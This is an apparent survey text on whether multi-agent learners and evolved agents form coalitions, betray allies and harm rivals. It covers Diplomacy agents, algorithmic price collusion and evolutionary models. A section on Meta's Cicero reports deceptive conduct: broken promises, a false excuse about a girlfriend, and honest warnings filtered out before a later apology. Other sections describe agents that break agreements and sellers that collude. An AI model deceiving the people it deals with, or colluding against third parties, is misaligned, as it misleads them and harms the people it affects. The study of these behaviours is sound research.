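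Keeping a pair together is a separate problem. Suppose Alice and Bob have been choosing each other, and Alice deserts Bob for Eve. If Eve chooses her too and Bob still chooses Alice, the round compares with a loyal one as follows:

| | Alice stays with Bob | Alice deserts Bob for Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 3 (2 from Eve, 1 from Bob) |
| Bob | 2 | −2 |
| Eve, previously sitting out | 0 | 2 |

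Alice keeps the extra point only until Bob stops choosing her. Leaving Bob is also risky, because if Eve does not choose Alice, Alice loses 2 points and gains only 1 from Bob, ending the round with −1. Even so, Alice has a short-term reason to leave, and Eve, like C in the division game, has a reason to tempt her.

In the five-player game Prisoner's Buddy, selfishly trained agents formed no pairs and ended with an average reward of 0. Agents trained with RUSP formed pairs that often lasted for the rest of the episode. These pairs were more stable when the agents had been less certain of their relationships in training. The pairs did little harm, because the agent left over could sit out and lose nothing. The results are therefore better evidence of loyalty than of joint aggression.

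### Oasis

Oasis is a harsher game, set in a simulated physical world. Three agents get 1 point for every step they stay alive and a large penalty when they die. Their health declines steadily, but they can restore it by eating. They can also reduce each other's health by attacking. There is enough food for only two agents. An agent that dies returns at the edge of the area after 100 steps.

Two agents can do well by keeping the third away from the food, but one of them may later have a reason to change sides. Suppose Alice and Bob drive Eve off, and Bob is hurt in the fight. When Eve returns in full health, Alice could join her against Bob or stay with Bob.

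Agents trained selfishly died about equally often, so no lasting pair seems to have kept a third agent from the food. RUSP agents earned more reward and died less often. With high uncertainty during training, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker concluded that two agents had learned to form a coalition and mostly exclude the third from the food.

This is the most direct evidence in these experiments of two learners ganging up on a third without a contract. Deaths are an indirect measure, however, because an agent that has just died starts again far from the food and could keep dying even if two stronger rivals were attacking it separately. Deaths were evenly spread among the selfish agents under the same rules, which suggests that RUSP changed how the agents treated each other. But the death count doesn't measure whether an agent would stay with a wounded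 ally when a stronger one was available.

Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary. Two agents on a fixed team against the third consistently controlled the food and earned more reward than the RUSP agents, so better teamwork was possible than RUSP produced. Team behaviour also took a long time to appear, and a thousand training iterations used about 3.8 million episodes. All the experiments used small groups, and as more agents share a reward, it becomes harder to tell whose actions led to it.

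RUSP agents learned to form coalitions while they had a stake in some of the others' success, and they were selfish only in the test. The results therefore do not show that selfish learning would have produced or preserved the same behaviour. Baker also reports informally that reputations emerged much more reliably when the random weights could be negative, meaning that some agents gained from others' losses.

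### Groups that designers assign

Some recent studies use "coalition" for groups in which agents never have to resist an offer from outside. Li and colleagues developed a method that splits agents into smaller groups, for example to attack different enemy units in the video game *StarCraft*. The method divides credit so that no agent should do better in another group. But all the agents share the same goal, so this is a division of labour.

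*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) divided twelve agents into three groups of four, each containing two pairs, by linking their rewards. Partway through one experiment, the researchers changed the links, and the agents had to learn to coordinate with new partners. This setup is useful for testing whether a method can detect groups from the agents' internal signals, but the agents did not choose their allies.

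### Can learners manage without help?

So Long Sucker, a four-player game co-invented by John Nash, is designed around temporary alliances and betrayal. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained agents by self-play on a version without negotiation. Players put chips on piles, capture piles and drop out if they have no chips on their turn. The last player left wins. A player can often choose who moves next, and so can favour another player without talking.

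The agents averaged 102 to 108 points out of a maximum of around 200, while random players averaged about −9. These scores are weak evidence of alliances, because an agent earned up to 5 points for each legal move and lost 5 for an illegal one, so it could score well just by learning the rules. The agents still made some illegal moves after training. Sharan and Adak did not measure alliances separately, but they concluded that the agents struggled with coalition dynamics.

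Learners have had more success in markets, where two sellers can keep prices high at their customers' expense. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) defines collusion as keeping payoffs above the Nash equilibrium level at a third party's expense. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that two sellers using Q-learning, the kind of learning rule used in Gathering, reached high prices without communicating. If one seller cut its price, the other retaliated.

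Retaliation can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each seller earns 10 per round at the high price, can earn 15 once by undercutting, and earns 6 per round in a price war. A seller who undercuts gains 5 once and then loses 4 in each round of the price war, so two rounds more than cancel the gain, ignoring discounting.

Newer results suggest that high prices don't always depend on threats. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) compared sellers that always met the same rival with sellers that regularly changed rivals. Each seller had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the price. Keeping the same rival raised profits, averaged over training, by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. The increase appeared in all 20 paired runs, and in all 25 further sets of runs with simple Q-learners that had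 no language model.

In half of the conditions, sellers could not see their rival's prices. Sellers who also had no message channel could not have punished a price cut, yet keeping the same rival still raised their prices. This effect lasted until the end of training, but when prices were visible, it had faded by then. At most of the prices that sellers settled on without seeing their rival's, a seller could have earned more by changing its price, so they were holding back. Arslan and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the data, so these findings are less certain than the main result.

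Their suggested explanation is that two sellers that keep meeting learn from the same sequence of prices. When one tries a high price, the other's profit rises too, whatever it is charging. Both sellers then raise their estimates of how profitable their recent prices are, and the estimates drift up together without either seller reacting to the other. Only about half of the researchers' predictions from this explanation had the right direction.

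The learning rule matters as well. The language model trained alone by policy gradient, which directly makes rewarded actions more likely, did not reach collusive prices. But *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that policy-gradient learners can move towards cooperation in social dilemmas if fixed rules determine who stays with whom and the agents differ enough in their behaviour. These rules are another form of help, because researchers impose them.

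High prices have emerged in more complex markets too. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), simulated bidders that were not designed to collude still kept prices above the competitive level, particularly when power network limits restricted supply. The study presents this as a warning, not a conclusive result. Sivachandran and Paleja cite evidence from real markets, including higher margins at German petrol stations where both local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms.

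Sivachandran and Paleja also tested a method for breaking up collusion, which lowers an agent's reward if its behaviour depends on whether its rival has just defected. An agent that punishes defection must behave differently after a rival defects than when it does not. The method substantially reduced collusion both in games where sellers choose prices and in those where they choose quantities. However, it should not affect sellers that cannot see their rival's prices, because they already have no way to treat the two cases differently.

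The two sellers come close to forming a coalition. They act together in a way that harms their customers, even though each could often gain by defecting. But with only two sellers in a market, neither has to choose a partner. And their customers are only a formula that turns prices into sales. It rewards a seller that cuts its price, but it cannot learn to make one seller a better offer, as C did to B in the division game.

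## Do agents that teach themselves Diplomacy learn to ally?

In the board game Diplomacy, a player left out of an alliance can try to break it up by offering one of the members a better deal. DORA, the first agent to learn the full seven-player game without human data, coordinates well with copies of itself but does badly when the other players are unfamiliar. Its scores do not show whether it forms alliances. The agents that have worked well with people all began their training on records of human games.

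### The game

Seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player starts with three or four centres and an equal number of units, and wins by holding 18 centres. Every turn, the players give orders to all their units at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit.

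An attack on a defended province usually needs support from another unit, which can belong to any player. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* that players almost have to cooperate to win, although only one player can win.

In the experiments below, if the game ends in a draw, player i scores Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ², where Cᵢ is its number of centres. This rule can reward a player for attacking an ally. Suppose Alice and Bob are allies with 12 centres each, and Eve has 10. Alice and Bob score 37% each and Eve 26%. If Alice takes three centres from Bob just before the end, she scores 55%, Bob 20% and Eve 25%.

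In "no-press" Diplomacy, players cannot talk, so they can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that is not under threat.

### How DORA learned

A player can have up to 17 units, with an average of 26 possible orders each, so there are often more than 10²⁰ ways to play a turn. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, dealt with this by training two neural networks from random settings. A value network estimates how well each player will do from a given position, and a proposal network suggests sets of orders worth considering. On each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

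1. It samples 250 sets of orders for each player from the proposal network and keeps the 50 most likely.
2. It approximates a Nash equilibrium among these candidates. To do so, it plays the turn over and over in simulation, uses the value network to judge the resulting positions, and shifts each player towards orders it would have done better to choose.
3. It looks for orders that the proposal network has overlooked. It takes a promising set, picks a place on the map and randomly changes the orders of the player's units around it. If the best of about 1,000 such variants beats the current equilibrium by a clear margin, the program adds it to the candidates and recalculates.
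4. It usually plays orders drawn from the equilibrium, and trains both networks on the result.

The value network learns by a rule similar to the one in Gathering:

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r(s) + γ Σₐ σ(a)V(f(s, a))]

Here σ(a) is the equilibrium probability that the players' orders are a, and f(s, a) is the position that follows. DORA assumes that all players will follow the equilibrium, whereas an agent in Gathering assumes that it will take its own best next action.

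The third step matters because one rare set of orders can decide a game. In one position against a human, only two of more than four million possible sets of orders would let Austria drive out a French army. The human found them quickly, while a random draw would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding them. In the seven-player game, an agent trained without this step scored 3.5% against six copies of a strong opponent. A short period of further training with the step raised its score to 8.0%.

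### Two players

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, where alliances are impossible. DORA played 26 games against five of the best players of this version, including the top-ranked one. It scored 87% on average, or 78% after an adjustment for luck in its own random choices.

An exploiter trained against a fixed DORA won 90.5% of its games. When DORA also searched for overlooked orders during play, the exploiter still won 85.8%. The result resembles the attacks on KataGo, but this exploiter had more help because it started from DORA's own networks and could calculate how likely DORA was to choose particular orders.

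### Seven players

Diplomacy has seven players, so equally good agents would score 14.3% each. Bakhtin and colleagues tested agents by playing one against six copies of another. The main opponent was SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues trained to imitate the play in 46,148 human games. SearchBot looks one turn ahead to improve on that imitation. The table also includes a "human-start agent", which began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play.

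| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

The two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. If skill alone determined the score, each would have scored about 14.3% against the other. Both did much worse, so an agent's score depends heavily on whether it trained with the other players in the game.

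Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the agents settled into incompatible equilibria, which can happen because of how support works in Diplomacy. Suppose Alice and Bob want to take a province from Eve. Alice can attack with Bob's support, or Bob can attack with Alice's. Either plan works, but if both players attack or both give support, they fail to take the province. Each plan is a Nash equilibrium of this small game because neither player gains by changing only their own order.

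Agents that learn together can settle on either plan, and a newcomer used to the other plan will fail to match them. A game contains many such choices. If two separate training runs each settled ten of them at random, with two options per choice, the chance of agreeing on all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

Self-play in seven-player Diplomacy can make an agent stronger among copies of itself without teaching it how other players behave. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem because all their equilibria have the same value, and a player that follows one will get at least that value on average, whichever equilibrium its opponent has learned.

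Starting from human games does not fully prevent this. The human-start agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. Further self-play seems to have moved it away from the conventions SearchBot learned from people.

### Is this an alliance?

The scores are good evidence that DORA learned to coordinate, but they do not measure alliances or betrayals. An outsider could do badly because the other six players support each other's attacks against it. It could also do badly because it misjudges which borders they will defend, even if they never help each other. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to count successful supports between players, measure how long pairs keep supporting each other, and record which players later attack their partners. Bakhtin and colleagues report no such counts.

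Coordination between copies of DORA also differs from a partnership between separate learners. All the copies use the same networks, so two of them can match their orders by making nearly the same calculation. The networks receive the current position, the previous one and recent orders. This input doesn't include a longer history of who helped or attacked each copy, so DORA could hardly learn to reward long-term loyalty or retaliate for old attacks.

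Experts were less impressed by DORA's play among humans than its results among its own copies would suggest. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked three expert players to assess anonymised games by four agents, including DORA. One expert thought DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people would do and did not allow for their desire for revenge. The other two said it picked too many fights and often gave unhelpful support.

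### Keeping self-play close to human play

The same study introduced Diplodocus, which does use human data. Its developers first trained a policy τ to imitate human games. During self-play, they then had each simulated player maximise

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where D measures how far the player's policy π is from the human one (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A large λ keeps play close to human habits, and a small λ lets the player depart from them when this gains enough. Diplodocus assumes that other players have a range of λ values, but it uses a small one for most of its own moves. It therefore expects fairly human behaviour from others while playing more for its own score.

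Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents, including DORA and two versions of Diplodocus, in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six humans, who did not know which player was the agent. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it is better than the best humans.

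All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but one rated the first-placed version's ability to cooperate as low, another as very strong and the third as good. Given this disagreement, a good score is a poor substitute for measuring alliance directly.

Diplodocus could also attack a player after appearing friendly. In *AI Finds A Way*, the expert player Markus Zijlstra describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical benefit. He took this as an offer to work together and left himself somewhat exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. His account describes the betrayal as the victim saw it, but does not show that Diplodocus had planned the attack when it gave the support.

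### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which plays the version in which players negotiate in private messages. Cicero uses a language model trained on internet text and then on 40,408 human games with dialogue. A planning system, trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from human play, chooses the moves. In 40 online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents.

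Meta AI, which built Cicero, tried to make it honest by linking its messages to its plans. Before Cicero writes to another player, its planning system supplies the orders it currently plans to give and those it predicts or seeks from the other player. The language model writes a message to fit these orders. Filters then remove many messages that contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score. Meta AI calls the resulting dialogue "largely honest and helpful" and presents Cicero's use of honesty as a strength, though it acknowledges that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans.

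Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, a definition that does not require an AI system to have intentions. In game transcripts, they found that Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, promised England support there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

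In Cicero's defense, it recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise might match the plan when Cicero makes it and become false later. The LessWrong post *we need to talk about cicero* reports that Mike Lewis, one of the developers, described such cases as changes of mind. The post accepts that a change of mind is technically possible even in the North Sea case, but argues that this is an absurd way to think about deception when the effect on the other player is the same.

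The North Sea case is the hardest to explain as a change of plan, because Cicero made the promise after discussing the attack. If the promise was sincere, Cicero's plan must have changed before the message to England and changed back afterwards. A record of the planned orders behind each message could show whether this happened, but Park and colleagues rely on Cicero's messages and moves. The girlfriend message is false, and tying Cicero's messages to its military orders does not prevent false small talk.

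Cicero could also mislead by saying nothing. According to Zijlstra, who helped develop it, the system would produce honest messages about a planned attack, but the filter would reject them all because sending them would hurt Cicero's chances, so the victim heard nothing. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time, and players often forgave it.

These examples do not show how often Cicero broke its word. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that an AI was taking part. Their software compared the moves that players promised in messages with the orders they gave:

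| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 0.76% |
| Humans to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 1.5% |

Yet people thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. They were poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five in 2,276 messages between humans. The software was unreliable too. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it could not detect when a player betrayed a general promise such as an alliance.

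The counts suggest that Cicero broke specific promises less often than its opponents did. This supports the developers' more cautious claim, but not the claim Park and colleagues attribute to Lewis, that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally. Cicero learned to negotiate from human messages, so neither side's evidence can show whether an agent would learn to deceive without human examples.

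### Agents that break agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, made promises easier to check by replacing free conversation with formal agreements. They took agents that had learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, froze their policies, and added rules for negotiating. Two agents could agree not to attack each other on the next turn, or agree on the exact orders both would give.

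When agreements were binding, like the contracts in Gifting, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that could not. Kramár and colleagues then added agents that could break their agreements. The more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep their agreement, then chose whichever orders looked best. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

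They tried two defences. One agent stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with it. The other punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing orders that maximised

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning and Vⱼ is the offender's. With α set to 1, it cared as much about lowering the offender's chance as about raising its own. When most players punished in this way, habitual agreement-breakers won less often than the punishers.

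An agent could still gain a little by timing its betrayals. Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent to keep its agreements until a betrayal would bring a large enough gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. Against six punishers, the best version kept 99.7–99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.0–1.7% more often than they did. When it broke an agreement, it typically did so late in the game, around turn 82 of 101 with non-aggression agreements. It went on to win about 53% of those games.

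Human players often follow a similar pattern, but the researchers wrote this agent's betrayal strategy and tuned two thresholds for when to use it, so the agent did not discover betrayal by trial and error. The researchers also wrote the rule for punishment. Punishing hurts the punisher too, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is not fully stable, since its members may do better if they stop punishing or start breaking agreements themselves.

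## What changes when agents reproduce and are selected?

Some simulations include reproduction and selection, either alongside reinforcement learning or instead of it. Agents that die young leave no offspring, so their traits become rarer, whereas a Diplomacy agent that loses every game still plays the next one. Under selection, behaviour that harms rivals can spread without being rewarded, and so can fighting that does the fighter more harm than good.

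### Learning and selection

Learning changes one agent's policy during its life, with an outcome that depends on how the reward is defined, whereas selection changes how common different kinds of agent are. Selection requires only that offspring inherit traits from their parents and that these traits affect how many offspring an agent leaves.

Selection can favour harming others because food and space are limited, so one agent's death makes room for another's offspring. The effect depends on whose offspring fill the gap. In an invented example, a world has room for 100 agents, and ten of them inherit a tendency to attack. Each attacker kills one peaceful agent, and two attackers die in the fighting, which leaves 8 attackers and 80 peaceful agents. If all survivors are equally likely to fill the 12 empty places with offspring, attackers fall from 10% of the population to about 9%, because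 every survivor benefits from the killing but only attackers take the risk of attacking. If the attackers' own offspring take their victims' ten places, attackers rise to about 18%.

### Neural MMO: survival without reproduction

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) studies large populations of learners in an environment modeled on online role-playing games. Each agent's only reward is 1 point for every step it stays alive. It starts with 32 units of food and 32 of water, uses one of each per step, and loses health when either runs out. A forest square provides 5 units of food and then takes 40 steps on average to regrow.

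Agents can attack in three ways. A close-range attack does 10 points of damage, enough to kill a healthy agent. A longer-range attack does 2 points, and a magic attack does 1 point and freezes its target for two steps. Each point of damage transfers a unit of food and a unit of water from the victim to the attacker, so a close-range kill can bring as much food as two forest squares.

Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them, then mixed the agents in tournaments. Agents from larger worlds always did better. The larger worlds also had more separate networks, one for every 16 agents, so the tournaments do not show whether the number of agents or the number of networks made the difference. Tests on a single map separated the two factors. With more agents, the population explored more of the map, and with more networks, the agents of each network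 tended to settle in a different area. In these tests, the researchers encouraged agents to spread out by making contact with other agents unfavourable.

Agents trained with combat easily beat agents trained only to forage when the tournament allowed fighting. They learned which attack to use and how to strike from the edge of their range. However, the software chose their targets, and the list of attacks had no option to hold fire, so the results show that agents learned how to fight but give little evidence of whether they would choose to. Suarez and colleagues also do not report how the number of attacks changed with population size, so their experiment cannot confirm the link between crowding and killing in the *MAgent* food game.

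Neural MMO has no selection. When an agent died, the software added a new one and chose its network at random, so a network whose agents killed many rivals gained no extra copies. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) describes a later version in which skilled fighters can keep others out of areas with plenty of food. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another, with items and a market, in which entrants scored by completing tasks.

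### Learners that have offspring

Agents can reproduce in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020). Five founders, each with a different gene, start on a 50-by-50 grid. An agent eats one unit of food per step and lives for at most about 50 steps. If it stores more than 20 units while at a fertile age, it produces a child with the same gene. Two hits kill an agent, and the killer takes half of the victim's food.

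At each step, an agent earns 1 point for every living agent that carries its gene, including itself. When it dies, it receives a final reward based on how well its relatives will do afterwards. The agents' behaviour went through four stages:

1. They learned to survive and to attack any agent they met.
2. They gathered enough food to reproduce. Relatives then met more often, and violence within families reached its peak.
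3. They learned to spare relatives and attack others, and the average lifespan reached its maximum.
4. Old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food to agents that could.

Abrantes and colleagues tested whether this cannibalism helped by blocking attacks within one family. Blocking them made the family smaller in the fourth stage but larger in earlier stages.

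The agents earned nothing for killing outsiders, but outsiders ate food that relatives could have used. Sparing relatives was easier than it would be in nature, because each agent received as input how closely it was related to its neighbours. The genes never mutated and did not determine how an agent behaved. The four stages therefore came from learning, under a reward that researchers had designed to match evolutionary success. They do not show that selection would have produced such a reward.

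In one run, Abrantes and colleagues named two disruptions the First and Second Family Wars, which occurred when families that had learned more slowly caught up and disturbed the more advanced ones. The evidence is a change in population statistics, which does not establish organised fighting, despite the names.

*Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem on Large-scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas, 2020) describes a larger simulation in which selection acted on inherited traits. The simulation began with 1,000 predators and 1,000 prey. Predators earned 1 point for a catch and prey lost 1 for being caught, so hunting was expected. In one version, each predator inherited an attack strength and each prey a resilience to attack. The software chose parents at random from the living agents, blended their trait values and occasionally added a random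 change. No reward depended directly on these traits, but agents that lived longer had more chances to become parents.

After 200,000 steps, average attack strength was about 5 and average resilience about 5.5. When the agents moved at random instead of using learned policies, both reached only about 3.5. Yamada and colleagues suggest that learning speeds up this arms race by making predators and prey meet more often.

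In another version, offspring inherited their parents' type of policy. Prey that moved at random died out first, followed by prey that had trained earlier but no longer learned. Prey that kept learning took over. Among predators, the two trained types remained about equally common.

### Hamilton's rule and rewards for kin

Biologists explain much of the help between relatives with a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A helping behaviour spreads if

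rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Suppose help costs the helper 1 offspring and gives the recipient 3. Between siblings, who have a relatedness of 1/2, rb is 1.5, so helping spreads. Between cousins, at 1/8, it is 0.375, so helping does not spread. The same arithmetic applies to harm. If an attacker gains 1 offspring by taking food that would have given its victim 3, the attack is favoured only when relatedness is below 1/3. Selection would then favour robbing a cousin but not a sibling.

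*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) turns inclusive fitness into a reward for learning agents. Each agent has a list of genes. Its reward is its own payoff plus each other agent's payoff multiplied by h, the share of positions at which the two agents' lists match.

Their experiments used Prisoner's Dilemmas on networks. In the first, 64 agents, one for each combination of six two-valued genes, all played against each other. They could tell their opponents apart but did not know their opponents' genes. Agents learned to cooperate with an opponent when h was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and without the reward for relatives they all defected. The reward nearly guarantees this result, since cooperating changes an agent's reward by hb − c. In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, but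 they lived in communities of identical relatives. They cooperated more when there were fewer links between communities.

The rest of the paper consists of proposals. Rosseau and colleagues plan a version of Neural MMO in which agents reproduce and their genes mutate. They expect this to produce an arms race of increasingly complex strategies, but they report no results from such a world.

One of their proposed cases involves three types of agent. A shares 60% of its genes with B and 60% with C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. Under one of the proposed rewards, an agent earns h points per step for every type still alive, including 1 point for its own. A's reward then depends on what happens to the others:

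| Outcome | A's reward per step |
|---|---|
| All three types survive | 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| A and B wipe out C | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| B and C destroy each other | 1 |

A does best by keeping B and C from fighting. If it cannot, it does better by joining one relative against the other than by letting both die. B loses 0.2 points per step if C dies out, so B has a reason to attack only if food is too scarce for all three. B and C could even be unrelated, if A shared one half of its genes with B and the other half with C. Fixed teams cannot produce this situation, because two agents on A's team are also on the same team as each other. It is an open question whether learners would mediate or form a coalition here.

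Selection can lead agents to help relatives without a reward term for doing so. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulated groups of eight robots that pushed food to a wall. A robot could keep the points for a food item or share them among the other seven. The robots did not learn, and 33 inherited genes determined each robot's neural network. Robots with more points passed on more copies of their genes.

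Waibel and colleagues tested every combination of five levels of relatedness (r) and five cost-benefit ratios (c/b) over 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever r exceeded c/b and rare whenever r was lower. The robots could not recognise kin, so they shared with the whole group, and whether sharing evolved depended on how closely related the group's members were on average.

### Robots that hid their food

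Among unrelated robots, selection also produced behaviour that kept rivals from food. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with food and poison. Robots gained points near the food and lost points near the poison, and they could emit blue light. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food could lose its place.

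The researchers varied whether colony members were identical or unrelated, and whether they selected the best robots or the best colonies. In three of the four combinations, robots evolved to signal where the food or the poison was, and their colonies did better than colonies without lights. The exception was unrelated robots selected individually, which tended to light up far from the food, while other robots still tended to approach the light. These colonies did worse than colonies without lights.

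*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) examines this case in more detail. At first the robots emitted light at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the light was brightest there and others evolved to follow it. Robots then evolved to emit less light near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. Some robots still lit up near food because, as the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so lighting up put a robot at less of a disadvantage.

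Hiding food is milder than tagging because no robot loses food it already has or has to leave the arena. But it reduces how much rivals eat, and it evolved even though the robots earned no points when a rival failed.

### Parochial altruists at war

The most widely known model of how selection could produce aggression between groups is that of Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. Its agents do not learn. Each inherits two traits that determine its behaviour for life. Altruists pay a cost to benefit everyone in their group, and parochial agents are hostile to other groups. The two traits give four types:

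| Type | Pays to help its group | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 agents, all of them tolerant non-altruists at first. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, a description of the program by the same researchers, sets out what happens in each generation:

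1. Each group meets another. If the shares of tolerant agents in the two groups are f₁ and f₂, the meeting is hostile with probability 1 − f₁f₂.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with probability D, the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. The group with more of these fighters wins with probability ½ + ½D, and otherwise the war is a draw.
3. Each fighter on either side dies with probability 14%. If one side wins, each remaining member of the losing group dies with probability 2.5D, and offspring of the winners take the places of the dead.
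4. If the meeting is peaceful, each tolerant agent gains 0.001 for every tolerant agent in the other group.
5. Within each group, altruists pay 0.01 each to create a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, a few offspring mutate, and a quarter of each group migrates.

Suppose parochial altruists make up 50% of one group and 30% of the other, and everyone else is tolerant. When the groups meet, the meeting is hostile with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%. A hostile meeting leads to war with probability 20%, so the chance of war is 13%. The stronger group wins a war with probability 60%. After a victory, about half of the losing group's remaining members die, and the winners' offspring replace them.

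Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone. An altruist gives up 0.01 and gets back only 0.02/26, or about 0.0008. A parochial agent misses out on up to 0.026 from peaceful contact. Group size is fixed, so a generous group produces no more offspring than a selfish one unless it wins territory. Only parochial altruists fight for territory. Tolerant altruists help their group but do not fight, while parochial non-altruists provoke hostility and leave the fighting to others. When enough agents have both traits, their group can defeat others and spread both traits together, even though offspring inherit each trait separately.

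Over tens of thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of agents were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Switches between the states were rare but could happen in fewer than 200 generations. Wars were most frequent when 40–70% of agents were parochial altruists, because groups were then more often unevenly matched.

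### What selection between groups adds

An agent in Gathering learns to attack because attacking gets it more apples. Choi and Bowles, by contrast, calculate that a parochial altruist in their model would, on average, leave more offspring if it switched to another type, even allowing for the greater risk that its group would lose a war. An independent learner rewarded for its own offspring would therefore tend to learn not to fight in that model.

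Selection between groups can spread self-sacrificing aggression, which individual reward alone would discourage, because groups with many fighters, called parochial altruists, replace groups with few. Evenly matched groups seldom go to war, so most victories are over groups with fewer parochial altruists, and most of the gains go to groups that already have many.

However, selection between groups does not always lead to aggression. In the robot experiment, selecting the best colonies instead of the best individuals replaced deceptive signals with helpful ones, even among unrelated robots. Those colonies never met, so they could not gain by harming each other, whereas a group in Choi and Bowles's model can expand only by defeating another.

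Kinship matters more in other models. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* describes work by Lehmann and Feldman in which kin selection favours costly fighting even in large groups, where average relatedness is low. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann, 2011) models two ways victory could benefit the winners. They can repopulate the defeated group's territory, or they can use captured resources to support a larger group at home.

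### How much depends on the chosen rules

In Choi and Bowles's model, wars depend on differences between groups, and migration reduces those differences. If a quarter of each group moved every generation, migration alone would shrink the gap between a group and the average to 75% of its original size after one generation and 32% after four. When Choi and Bowles raised the migration rate or made groups larger, there were fewer parochial altruists and fewer war deaths.

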